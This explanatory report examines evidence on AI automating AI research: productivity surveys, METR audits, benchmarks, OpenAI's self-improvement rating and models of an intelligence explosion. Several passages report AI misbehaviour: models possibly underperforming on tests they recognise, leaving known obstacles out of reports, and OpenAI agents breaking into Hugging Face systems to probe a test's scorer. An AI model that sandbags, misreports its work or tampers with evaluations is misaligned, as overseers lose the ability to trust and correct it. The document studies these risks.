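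By October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average, about double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Most of these answers came from informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had raised a similar concern about Anthropic's February risk report, citing METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

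Outside estimates have been much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in the spring of 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. That estimate did not take into account Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, the model in the March poll, so a better model may explain part of the difference, though probably not all of it.

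METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports the best-known experiment on whether programmers can judge their own speed. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They supplied 246 real tasks from these projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they believed it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

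The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is a poor guide to 2026. The developers' mistake about it is more relevant, because they had just done the work both with and without AI, on code they knew well, and still thought AI had sped them up. Anthropic's staff had a harder question to answer, since many of them no longer do any comparable work without AI. One employee said in 2026 that they hadn't personally written code for about five months.

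METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers. Those who had taken part in the first experiment finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new participants about 4% faster, though in both groups the data were compatible with no effect. METR didn't trust these results much. Some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and such refusals become more likely as AI gets more useful. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they left out tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI.

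Even accurate measurements of coding speed don't show what happens to the code afterwards. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan summarised in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't show a matching increase, so most of the extra activity had not reached users as extra software.

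AI research involves a chain of steps between writing code and getting a result, and OpenAI notes that a failure at any step can hold up the rest. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. But the company had far more computing capacity by then, so some of the increase would probably have happened without agents. OpenAI doubts that overall progress will keep up with these counts.

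Commercial software is an imperfect comparison. A software release needs customers, marketing and support, while a laboratory experiment only needs to work. An AI company can also reuse a small improvement in its models many times. The 30% is therefore not an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, but it shows how large the gap between activity and output can be in a nearby field.

### What people still do

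The work left to people is mostly making decisions. Staff at OpenAI set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Staff at Anthropic make similar judgements, including when to give up on an approach, and review code, although Claude now does some of the reviewing. Anthropic told METR that AI advances its research mainly by assisting people, not through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

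Anthropic has tried to measure one small part of this judgement. It went through real research sessions from January to March 2026 and picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed different Claude models only the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

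This comparison favors the models, because Anthropic chose moments at which it already knew the researcher had made a mistake. When it repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than either percentage, and suggests that Claude is getting better at noticing when an investigation is going wrong. The test doesn't cover the separate skill of choosing which investigation to begin.

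Anthropic argues that this remaining part may not hold progress back much. It says that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appear years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that. If people spend their time on the small share of work that sets the direction, each person can direct far more work than before, even if Claude never learns to choose problems well.

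OpenAI is more cautious about the same trend. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck, and says that computing capacity may become a tighter limit too. Anthropic has already seen some of this, as its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company has the capacity to pursue. The two companies' views would differ on how much it matters which experiments researchers choose. Running many more experiments will speed up research if most reasonable ones teach researchers something useful, but people will still set much of the pace if a few well-chosen experiments account for most of the progress.

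### What outsiders have checked

Until late 2026, almost all of this evidence came from companies reporting on themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases". The companies choose which figures to publish and when, and have reasons to present them favourably. Anthropic, for instance, was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR examined its data.

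METR's work at Anthropic improved considerably on this. Between August and October 2026, its researchers saw results from unreleased models and data on training and computing, and interviewed staff. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster, but accepted that hiding it makes METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

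Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, which it thought the models might plausibly have crossed already. Someone who read only Anthropic's public reports would have had little means of reaching that judgement.

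METR's investigation covered only Anthropic. No outside group has published a comparable check of OpenAI's success rates or Google's share of AI-written code, and no one outside Anthropic has published a second rating of the tasks behind Anthropic's automation index. A fairly simple test would be to have human experts grade a random sample of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, then publish how often the two agree.

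Other measures would depend less on anyone's judgement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other measures, the share of a company's research spending that goes on capital. If AI is taking over the work, spending on chips should grow relative to spending on staff. Bigger experiments could cause the same shift, so this measure wouldn't be conclusive on its own, but auditors could verify it from the accounts. Anthropic has also promised to let several outside organisations place evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to its employees', as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

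## Can AI systems carry out AI research on their own when tested?

The companies' own records show what AI and people achieve together. Tests show more clearly what AI can do alone, because the tester decides how much help to give. In some tests, AI has to write a faster version of an existing program, and another program can score the result by timing it and checking that it is correct. In others, AI has to produce research that only experts can judge. AI systems now do extremely well when a program can score the result, but in one recent test experts rejected both papers that AI agents wrote.

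Wijk, Lin and colleagues wrote in *RE-Bench* (2024) that few tests of AI research ability existed, and that no highly realistic one compared AI directly with people. They built such a test for METR, giving AI agents and human experts the same research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high. The 2024 agents made quick gains and then levelled off, while the experts kept finding improvements.

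### Tasks with a fixed score

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. It gives Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, and calls Claude superhuman at this part of research.

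That is probably fair, but it doesn't mean that Claude is 13 times as good as the researcher. Speed gains multiply, so a fourfold gain is two doublings and a 52-fold gain is between five and six. If a person kept doubling the speed at the same rate, they would reach a 52-fold gain in roughly 11 to 23 hours. Later doublings are usually harder, so a real researcher would probably take much longer and might never get there. Anthropic's estimate covers only the first few hours of human work, and the 2024 results suggest that people do relatively better with more time.

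The result also doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times as fast. How much anyone can speed up a program depends on how slow it was to begin with. Specialists have spent years tuning the code that trains frontier models, which leaves much less to gain.

A test on a working product gave a more modest result. *Auto-Optim* (Somov, 2026) describes how HeyGen, a company that makes AI video software, gave Claude Code the decoder of a video model, the part that turns the model's internal numbers into pictures. The agent cut the decoding time on one Nvidia H100 chip by a factor of three, from 14.47 seconds to 4.79. HeyGen's engineers had earlier reached the same speed by hand after 105 experiments. The agent needed 18, without being given their solution.

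People stepped in once during this run, which Somov presents as having no human in the loop. The agent had got the time down to 6.64 seconds with standard techniques, then kept adjusting settings that changed it by a fraction of a per cent. HeyGen added a rule that changes under 1% count as noise, and that after two such changes the agent must restructure whatever part of the program takes the most time. A few experiments later, the agent rewrote the way the decoder stores intermediate results, and the time fell to 4.82 seconds in one step. The engineers hadn't told the agent what to change, but they knew from their own work that a larger change would help. Someone facing a new problem wouldn't know when to add such a rule.

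The agent stopped when it measured the chip as busy 99.8% of the time. Somov takes this to be the limit of the hardware, but it is more likely the limit of that particular design, since a chip can be fully busy with work that a better method would avoid.

HeyGen adapted its method from autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy that applies the same loop to training. An agent changes the code that trains a model, measures the result, and keeps the change only if it helped. This comes close to AI improving AI, since the agent improves the process that produces models. But a person still picks the measure, and the agent can only find improvements that show up in short runs that use little compute. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or make it worse.

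Reproducing other people's results is a step closer to research. In CORE-Bench, a model receives a published paper's code and data and must repeat the analysis to check whether the findings hold up. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. This could save laboratories a lot of time, because researchers often begin by getting someone else's method to work. Still, the model starts with a paper that describes what to look for and roughly what the results should be.

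### OpenAI's "High" rating

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released two versions of a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, along with a report on their abilities and risks. The report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), rates Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with that rating, though an earlier internal model may also have met the standard. Sol did not meet it, although the two models have the same ratings for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

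The rating comes from OpenAI's policy for dangerous abilities, the *Preparedness Framework*. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a High model could make existing routes to severe harm worse, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. The full policy lists self-improvement as one of three areas it tracks, because faster AI progress could make AI harder for people to control. Under the 2025 edition, a model rates High in this area if its help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

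A model can therefore be rated High without doing any research on its own. The standard covers AI-assisted development, so a laboratory could meet it while people still made every important decision. OpenAI has a further level, Critical, for something much closer to full automation. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises that level as too permissive and impossible to measure. The November rating may also use different wording from the 2025 edition. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy.

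OpenAI used five tests for the rating. In Internal Research Debugging, the model gets the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment and must find what went wrong. In KernelGen 1P, it writes a kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a chip. The kernel must run faster on an OpenAI chip than an existing version does and produce the same output. OpenAI calls these two "Initial Stage" tests.

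The three "Secondary Stage" tests are closer to building a model. In NanoGPT, the model being tested must shorten the time it takes to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy. People also compete publicly on this task. In PostTrainBench Lite, it must improve an already trained language model at one task through further training, within a fixed budget of time and compute. In MLE-Bench Revised, it trains a machine learning model on data from a competition, and OpenAI ranks the predictions against reference solutions.

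In his commentary on the card, Mowshowitz calls the NanoGPT result a huge jump. He thinks it shows how quickly AI can go from little help to very helpful on a task once it gets good enough. Other scores fell, and he wishes OpenAI had shown more curiosity about why. He thinks the five tests don't give a full picture on their own but are good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff see in daily use.

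All five tests set the goal in advance, and none requires the model to choose the research question. This helps explain how Astra could earn a High rating only a few months after OpenAI's own agents had needed frequent help with half-day tasks. An assistant that needs correcting can still save a researcher a lot of time. PostTrainBench Lite comes closest to recursive self-improvement because one model improves another, but people choose the task and the budget, and the improved model doesn't go on to improve anything else.

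The tests seem to measure something that general benchmarks miss. Astra and Sol have very close scores on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but only Astra is rated High for self-improvement. Mowshowitz notes that several other tests also clearly separated the two models. Someone who followed only an overall score would have had little warning that Astra was much better at AI research tasks.

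The tests may also understate what Astra can do. The card reports that it showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested. Mowshowitz suspects that it underperformed on some of the biology questions for this reason, deliberately or not, though he offers this only as his best guess from mixed results. If it did the same on the research tests, those scores would be too low. In everyday use, researchers who rely on the models' reports may instead think the work went better than it did, because both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about.

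A week after the launch, OpenAI added a version of GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers. Geekweek's Polish news article *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that this version is also rated High for self-improvement. According to Geekweek, the rating means that the model can propose improvements to code, training or model design by itself but still needs human supervision.

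### Open problems

For the April 2026 project in which its agents beat two human researchers, Anthropic chose to study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem with no known method to follow. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them in experiments they designed themselves, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

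The project was open-ended in method but had a numerical score. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did the task by itself. The ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. In between was the strong model trained by the weak one, and its score was the share of the gap it recovered:

(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, and the agents recovered 97%. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, for example, the humans would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%. The humans worked for about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour.

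The agents had perhaps ten times as much working time as the two researchers, who might have made much more progress with 800 hours of their own. But a laboratory that wants an answer cares more about cost and waiting time than about a fair comparison. Agents can work in parallel and overnight, and few laboratories would hesitate to run them at that hourly price.

A bigger problem is that the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A method can score well by exploiting quirks in the test's small models and data, and agents searching for a higher score will tend to find such methods even if they aren't trying to cheat. Anthropic could compute the score only because it already knew the correct answers. When people need to supervise a model that knows more than they do, they won't have those answers, so no one will be able to measure how much of the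 gap remains.

Anthropic's test of choosing the next research step has a less reliable scorer. At moments when the researcher had gone wrong, a Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out and had to guess where the alternative would have led. A suggestion can sound sensible in hindsight and still not work. Running a sample of the suggestions would be slow and fairly expensive, but would show how often the judge is right.

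The hardest test is to let agents do a whole piece of research and ask experts whether it is any good. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* In their "shadow evaluations", agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

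Two papers are a small sample, and NeurIPS rejects about three quarters of the papers people submit. If the authors applied a similar standard, two ordinary human papers would both fail more than half of the time. The authors may also have been unusually strict, since they knew the subject well and had their own answer in mind. How the agents failed is more informative than the verdict. Engineering didn't hold them back, so the weakness must have been in what they chose to test or what they concluded from it. This fits Anthropic's view that Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them at choosing goals.

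Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the best models. Nobody appears to have published the same test on GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's latest models, though both companies now report much better results on tasks with a fixed score. Those results are weak evidence about full automation, because the older agents could already do the engineering. Repeating the test with perhaps 20 papers, and with judges who didn't know which papers people had written, would provide better evidence than another record on a speed test.

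### Why the scorer matters so much

A system that works alone needs some way to tell whether its last change helped. If no person checks, it relies on an automated scorer, whose mistakes can make it keep a bad change or reject a good one. Research on AI-written kernels shows that such mistakes can be common. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that success in generating kernels depends heavily on the quality of the validator, the program that accepts or rejects each attempt.

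The usual validator runs a kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed size and accepts it if the output is close enough to that of a trusted version. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shrestha, 2026) presents a much stricter validator with twelve checks and applies it to 2,638 AI-written kernels that a public system had already accepted as correct. Of these, 39.5% were broken regardless of the error margin chosen. Counting every violation, 62.1% failed at least one check.

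Some of the faults are easy to miss. A kernel may return an ordinary number where the right answer is infinity, give different results from one run to the next, or fail when the input changes size. Other kernels add up long lists of numbers with too little precision. In fp16, a common 16-bit number format, 2,048 plus 1 is still 2,048 because the format can't represent 2,049. A kernel that repeatedly adds one to a running total in fp16 would therefore get stuck at 2,048, and a test on a short list wouldn't reveal the error.

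Not all of these faults would matter in practice, since some involve inputs that a particular model may never produce. Shrestha also designed the checks that the kernels failed, though he varied the thresholds and inspected a sample by hand. The standard test accepted 1,487 kernels that the stricter one rejected, and rejected only 14 that the stricter one accepted. Published success rates for AI-written kernels are therefore probably too high. The audit can't show whether OpenAI's KernelGen 1P has the same weakness, because that depends on how OpenAI checks that the outputs match.

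A weak scorer becomes less reliable when an agent searches repeatedly for the best score. Suppose that one in 20 of the programs that pass a check is wrong, and that the wrong ones run fastest because they skip part of the work. A person who writes a single passing program has a 5% chance of ending up with a wrong one. A loop that produces 100 passing programs and keeps the fastest has about a 99% chance of keeping a wrong one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). More attempts make the loop more likely to find whatever the scorer gets wrong, even if the agent isn't trying to cheat, so agents that use more compute to make more attempts also need better checks.

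HeyGen dealt with this by freezing its quality check. Every version of the decoder had to reproduce the original video closely, and the agent couldn't edit the program that made the comparison. A frozen check works well when there is already a correct output to compare with. It stops an agent from changing the test, but doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

Agents that can act on the systems around them may probe or tamper with the system that scores them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After investigating, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The GPT-6.2 card describes a related danger inside a laboratory. A model could alter the code or results of an evaluation, produce unsuitable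 training data, or give researchers a misleading account of an experiment. Such actions might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but if checks missed them, they would damage later models.

The survey of 1,250 papers described earlier finds the same dependence across the field. It classifies each system by what the system improves and how much people remain involved, from regular human input to a fully closed loop. Published systems work best when they refine something within known bounds, where progress is measurable and eventually levels off. Companies already use such loops routinely. Open-ended improvement, where each gain leads to further gains without a set end point, is still limited on every scale the survey measures, including by compute and the need for evidence from outside the system.

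The survey also ranks the signals used in place of human judgement by how reliable they are. Formal verifiers, which are programs that can prove an answer correct, rank highest, and a model's assessment of its own work ranks lowest. Researchers have demonstrated more self-improvement in systems with better signals. Systems with weak signals tend to confirm their own errors or produce less and less varied output. Published papers leave out whatever companies keep secret, so a loop with less human involvement could exist inside a laboratory, but it would also need a reliable signal.

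AI companies can automate more of their research by building better checks. Programs could test much of what people now judge by eye, and each new test would let agents work alone on another part of the research. The survey treats deciding what is worth testing as a separate problem. A verifier can't solve that problem, because it can only score answers to the question it has been given. In Anthropic's supervision project, people chose the question before the agents started.

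## When does AI help with research become a loop that sustains itself?

AI help with research becomes a self-sustaining loop when each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Below that threshold, progress is still faster than people could make alone, but it doesn't keep accelerating by itself. Economists have expressed this condition as a formula, and their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, partly because they don't all describe the same stage of automation.

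### The condition

Cunningham and colleagues first consider research done by people alone. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, so that A doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Researchers add to A each month. Progress accelerates if the monthly addition grows faster than A, because A's percentage growth rate then rises.

Past discoveries increase the monthly addition by giving researchers better tools, but reduce it by using up the easiest ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

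Economists describe the net effect with the direct elasticity, which is the percentage change in the monthly addition when A rises by 1% and the number of researchers stays the same. If it equals 1, the addition grows in proportion to A and the growth rate is steady. If it is below 1, growth slows unless the number of researchers grows. The elasticity is well below 1 in the older industries where ideas have become harder to find, and studies of software and AI algorithms have also estimated it to be below 1.

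AI adds a second route. Let C stand for the capability of AI systems. Better algorithms raise C, and more capable AI then helps to find better algorithms. Suppose that a 1% rise in A raises C by 2%, and that each 1% rise in C increases the monthly addition by 0.4%. The route through AI then increases the addition by 0.8%, since the two effects multiply. If the direct elasticity is 0.4, the total is 1.2. The addition has grown by 1.2% while A has grown by only 1%, so the growth rate has gone up by about 0.2%. In general, progress accelerates with a fixed number of researchers and chips if:

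direct elasticity + (effect of A on C × effect of C on progress) > 1

If the total stays constant as A grows, multiplying A by ten multiplies its growth rate by 10^(total − 1). The table shows three cases with the same direct elasticity but different amounts of help from AI.

| Direct elasticity | Route through AI | Total | Growth rate after A rises tenfold | Time for the next tenfold rise, if this one took two years |
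|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | × 0.50 | 4 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | × 1 | 2 years |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | × 1.58 | 15 months |

When the total is 0.7, the growth rate falls to half its earlier level with AI, and would fall to a quarter without it. A laboratory could therefore benefit a great deal from AI researchers and still be well short of a self-sustaining loop.

This condition leaves out the chips and data that companies buy with the revenue from better AI. Cunningham and colleagues derive a longer condition that includes them, and it could hold even if the software loop could not sustain itself alone. They apply only the shorter condition to current data, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

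### How strong the loop is now

Nobody has a good measure of how much the search for algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimated the other parts of the loop and worked out how large this effect would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. They combined staff, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity, research effort, and split the loop into three factors whose product must be greater than one.

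One factor is the return to research, or how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. When both grow steadily, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year, according to a 2024 estimate. Staff numbers and computing for experiments have also each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about one.

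Across many models in Epoch AI's data, those trained with ten times as much compute score about 15 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues use this to estimate how efficiency affects capability. They assume that better algorithms work like extra compute, so a tenfold gain in efficiency should also raise the score by about 15 points.

The remaining factor is the effect of capability on research effort. With a return of one, the next tenfold gain in efficiency requires ten times as much research as the last. For it to arrive just as quickly, the 15 extra ECI points must make research about ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at 15% more research productivity for each ECI point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made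 its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity actually rises by about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. The researchers assume that AI gave engineers no clear speed-up at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026. A gain of 9% per point compounds to roughly four times over 16 points.

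The gap between 9% and 15% compounds. If the best models gain 15 points a year, research becomes 3.6 times as productive after a year at 9% per point, and 8.1 times as productive at 15%. (The threshold is nearer 17% before rounding, which is why 8.1 falls short of the tenfold gain.) A self-sustaining loop would have to deliver a gain of this size every year without new staff or chips.

The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and the staff who reported it were using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The fourfold figure also covers only people's output, while research effort includes experiments. If people's work accounted for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive would increase the total only about 1.6 times, or 3% per ECI point. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers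 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 2% to 4% per point, before adjusting for experiments.

Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Given the 15% threshold, that would mean each ECI point now adds only 1.5% to 3%. This is close to the figures from METR's survey or from counting experiments, so his claim is closer to the paper's data than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Much of the disagreement is about whether to believe staff who say AI has made them four times as productive, and how much of such a gain carries over to research as a whole. Naam also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

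But an average since early 2025 can hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Anthropic's staff reported a doubling between Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model in October 2026. If that report is accurate, the gain would pass the threshold as long as the two models were less than about 4.5 ECI points apart. The staff's answers are too weak as evidence to show that Anthropic has passed it, but they do show that the 9% average can't rule it out.

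The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency across the whole process of building a model improves tenfold each year, not threefold. With the same growth in research effort, this would double the return to research and cut the threshold to between 7% and 8%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than the calculation assumes, each doubling of effort yields less, and the threshold should be higher.

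Another weakness is the assumption that better algorithms can substitute for more training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. If this pattern were extreme, better algorithms would raise capability only if training compute also grew. Cunningham and colleagues offer a partial answer: developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they kept increasing the size of their runs, and a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that work well on small runs.

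The ECI is also a poor guide to research skill. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol have nearly the same score but different self-improvement ratings, so the research gain from one more point will depend on which abilities improved. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The formula is more useful than the number it produced because it shows which quantities would change the answer.

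### What happens if AI takes over the research

Much of the work on software intelligence explosions has been about a later stage, when AI has already automated AI research. In their 2025 report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson conclude that feedback could then overcome diminishing returns and significantly speed up progress. As in the earlier example of a laboratory staffed entirely by AI, the outcome at this stage depends mainly on the return to research, and no longer on how much each new model helps human researchers.

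In the simplest version of this argument, a return of one means that each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the one before. With a return of two, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the one before, and with a return of one half, it takes twice as long. Tadepalli compares his own estimate with several earlier ones, including those by Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

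| Estimate | What it covers | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | doubling times in several domains | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the compute needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

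Most of the central values are above one, but most of the ranges extend below it. Results from chess programs and image classifiers also may not be a reliable guide to frontier language models. The estimate for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable to an explosion.

Tadepalli thinks it is a mistake to look only at efficiency. Standard models of research treat talent as a quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute.

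A self-sustaining loop needs AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough, because the slower of the two determines the pace in the long run. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing for its own tasks, but the work left to people limits progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more and more tasks with the same chips, so each task gets less computing.

For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a given task falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Research staff grow by a factor of about 2.4, which gives a return of 1.07. Whether the return is above one depends on what counts as research input. Tadepalli counts only staff, but Cunningham and colleagues include computing for experiments and assume that research input triples each year, which would lower the return to about 0.84.

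His estimate for capability is much higher, at 3.45. He starts from METR's time horizon, which doubled about every 131 days from 2023, and attributes just under half of the growth to better software. He uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how much research a longer horizon would automate. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

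METR chose those tasks to test AI, so their lengths may differ from those of real research tasks. If real research contains more long projects, AI will take it over more slowly. But at the low end of Tadepalli's range for this part of the estimate, with his other inputs unchanged, the capability return is still about 1.4. Efficiency therefore seems the more likely limit in his model.

Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He says this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs come from old and noisy data. The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves. In the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved slowest, the loop never sustained itself, while in the fastest fifth it sustained itself in 85% of simulations.

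These results are compatible with those of Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether the loop sustains itself now, while people still do much of the research. Tadepalli's condition describes where the loop ends up as AI takes over nearly all the research. In both papers, the return to research is about one. A laboratory could fail Cunningham and colleagues' test today and pass Tadepalli's later, as AI's share of the research grows.

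Tadepalli's model leaves out factors that could change the result in either direction. It has no limit on computing for experiments, though such a limit could prevent an explosion. It also treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as simply a more efficient worker, so it can't capture an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

### How an acceleration can fizzle out

A loop can pass the threshold for a while and then fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of building a model than with others, which could cause a "growth spurt". Suppose a training process has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that step ten times as efficient would make the whole process only 1.8 times as efficient, and no improvement to that step could more than double the efficiency of the whole process. At the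 start, a 1% gain in the improved step raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After the tenfold improvement, the same gain raises it by less than 0.1%.

Some parts also have little room left for improvement. If a kernel already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, no one can make it more than twice as fast. Because programs can easily check these gains, AI might make large ones quickly and then have to work on problems where progress is much slower.

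In an experiment METR published in July 2026, AI agents ran out of easy gains while trying to shorten the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that OpenAI also uses in its tests. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but roughly stopped making progress after METR had spent a few thousand dollars on a run. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but they could keep finding gains after the agents had levelled off. The agents' results came from a single run, and OpenAI's newest model has since done much better on NanoGPT, so the stopping point has probably moved. It matters to the loop how much further agents get with extra spending, because cheaper inference can speed up research only if additional AI work still finds something useful.

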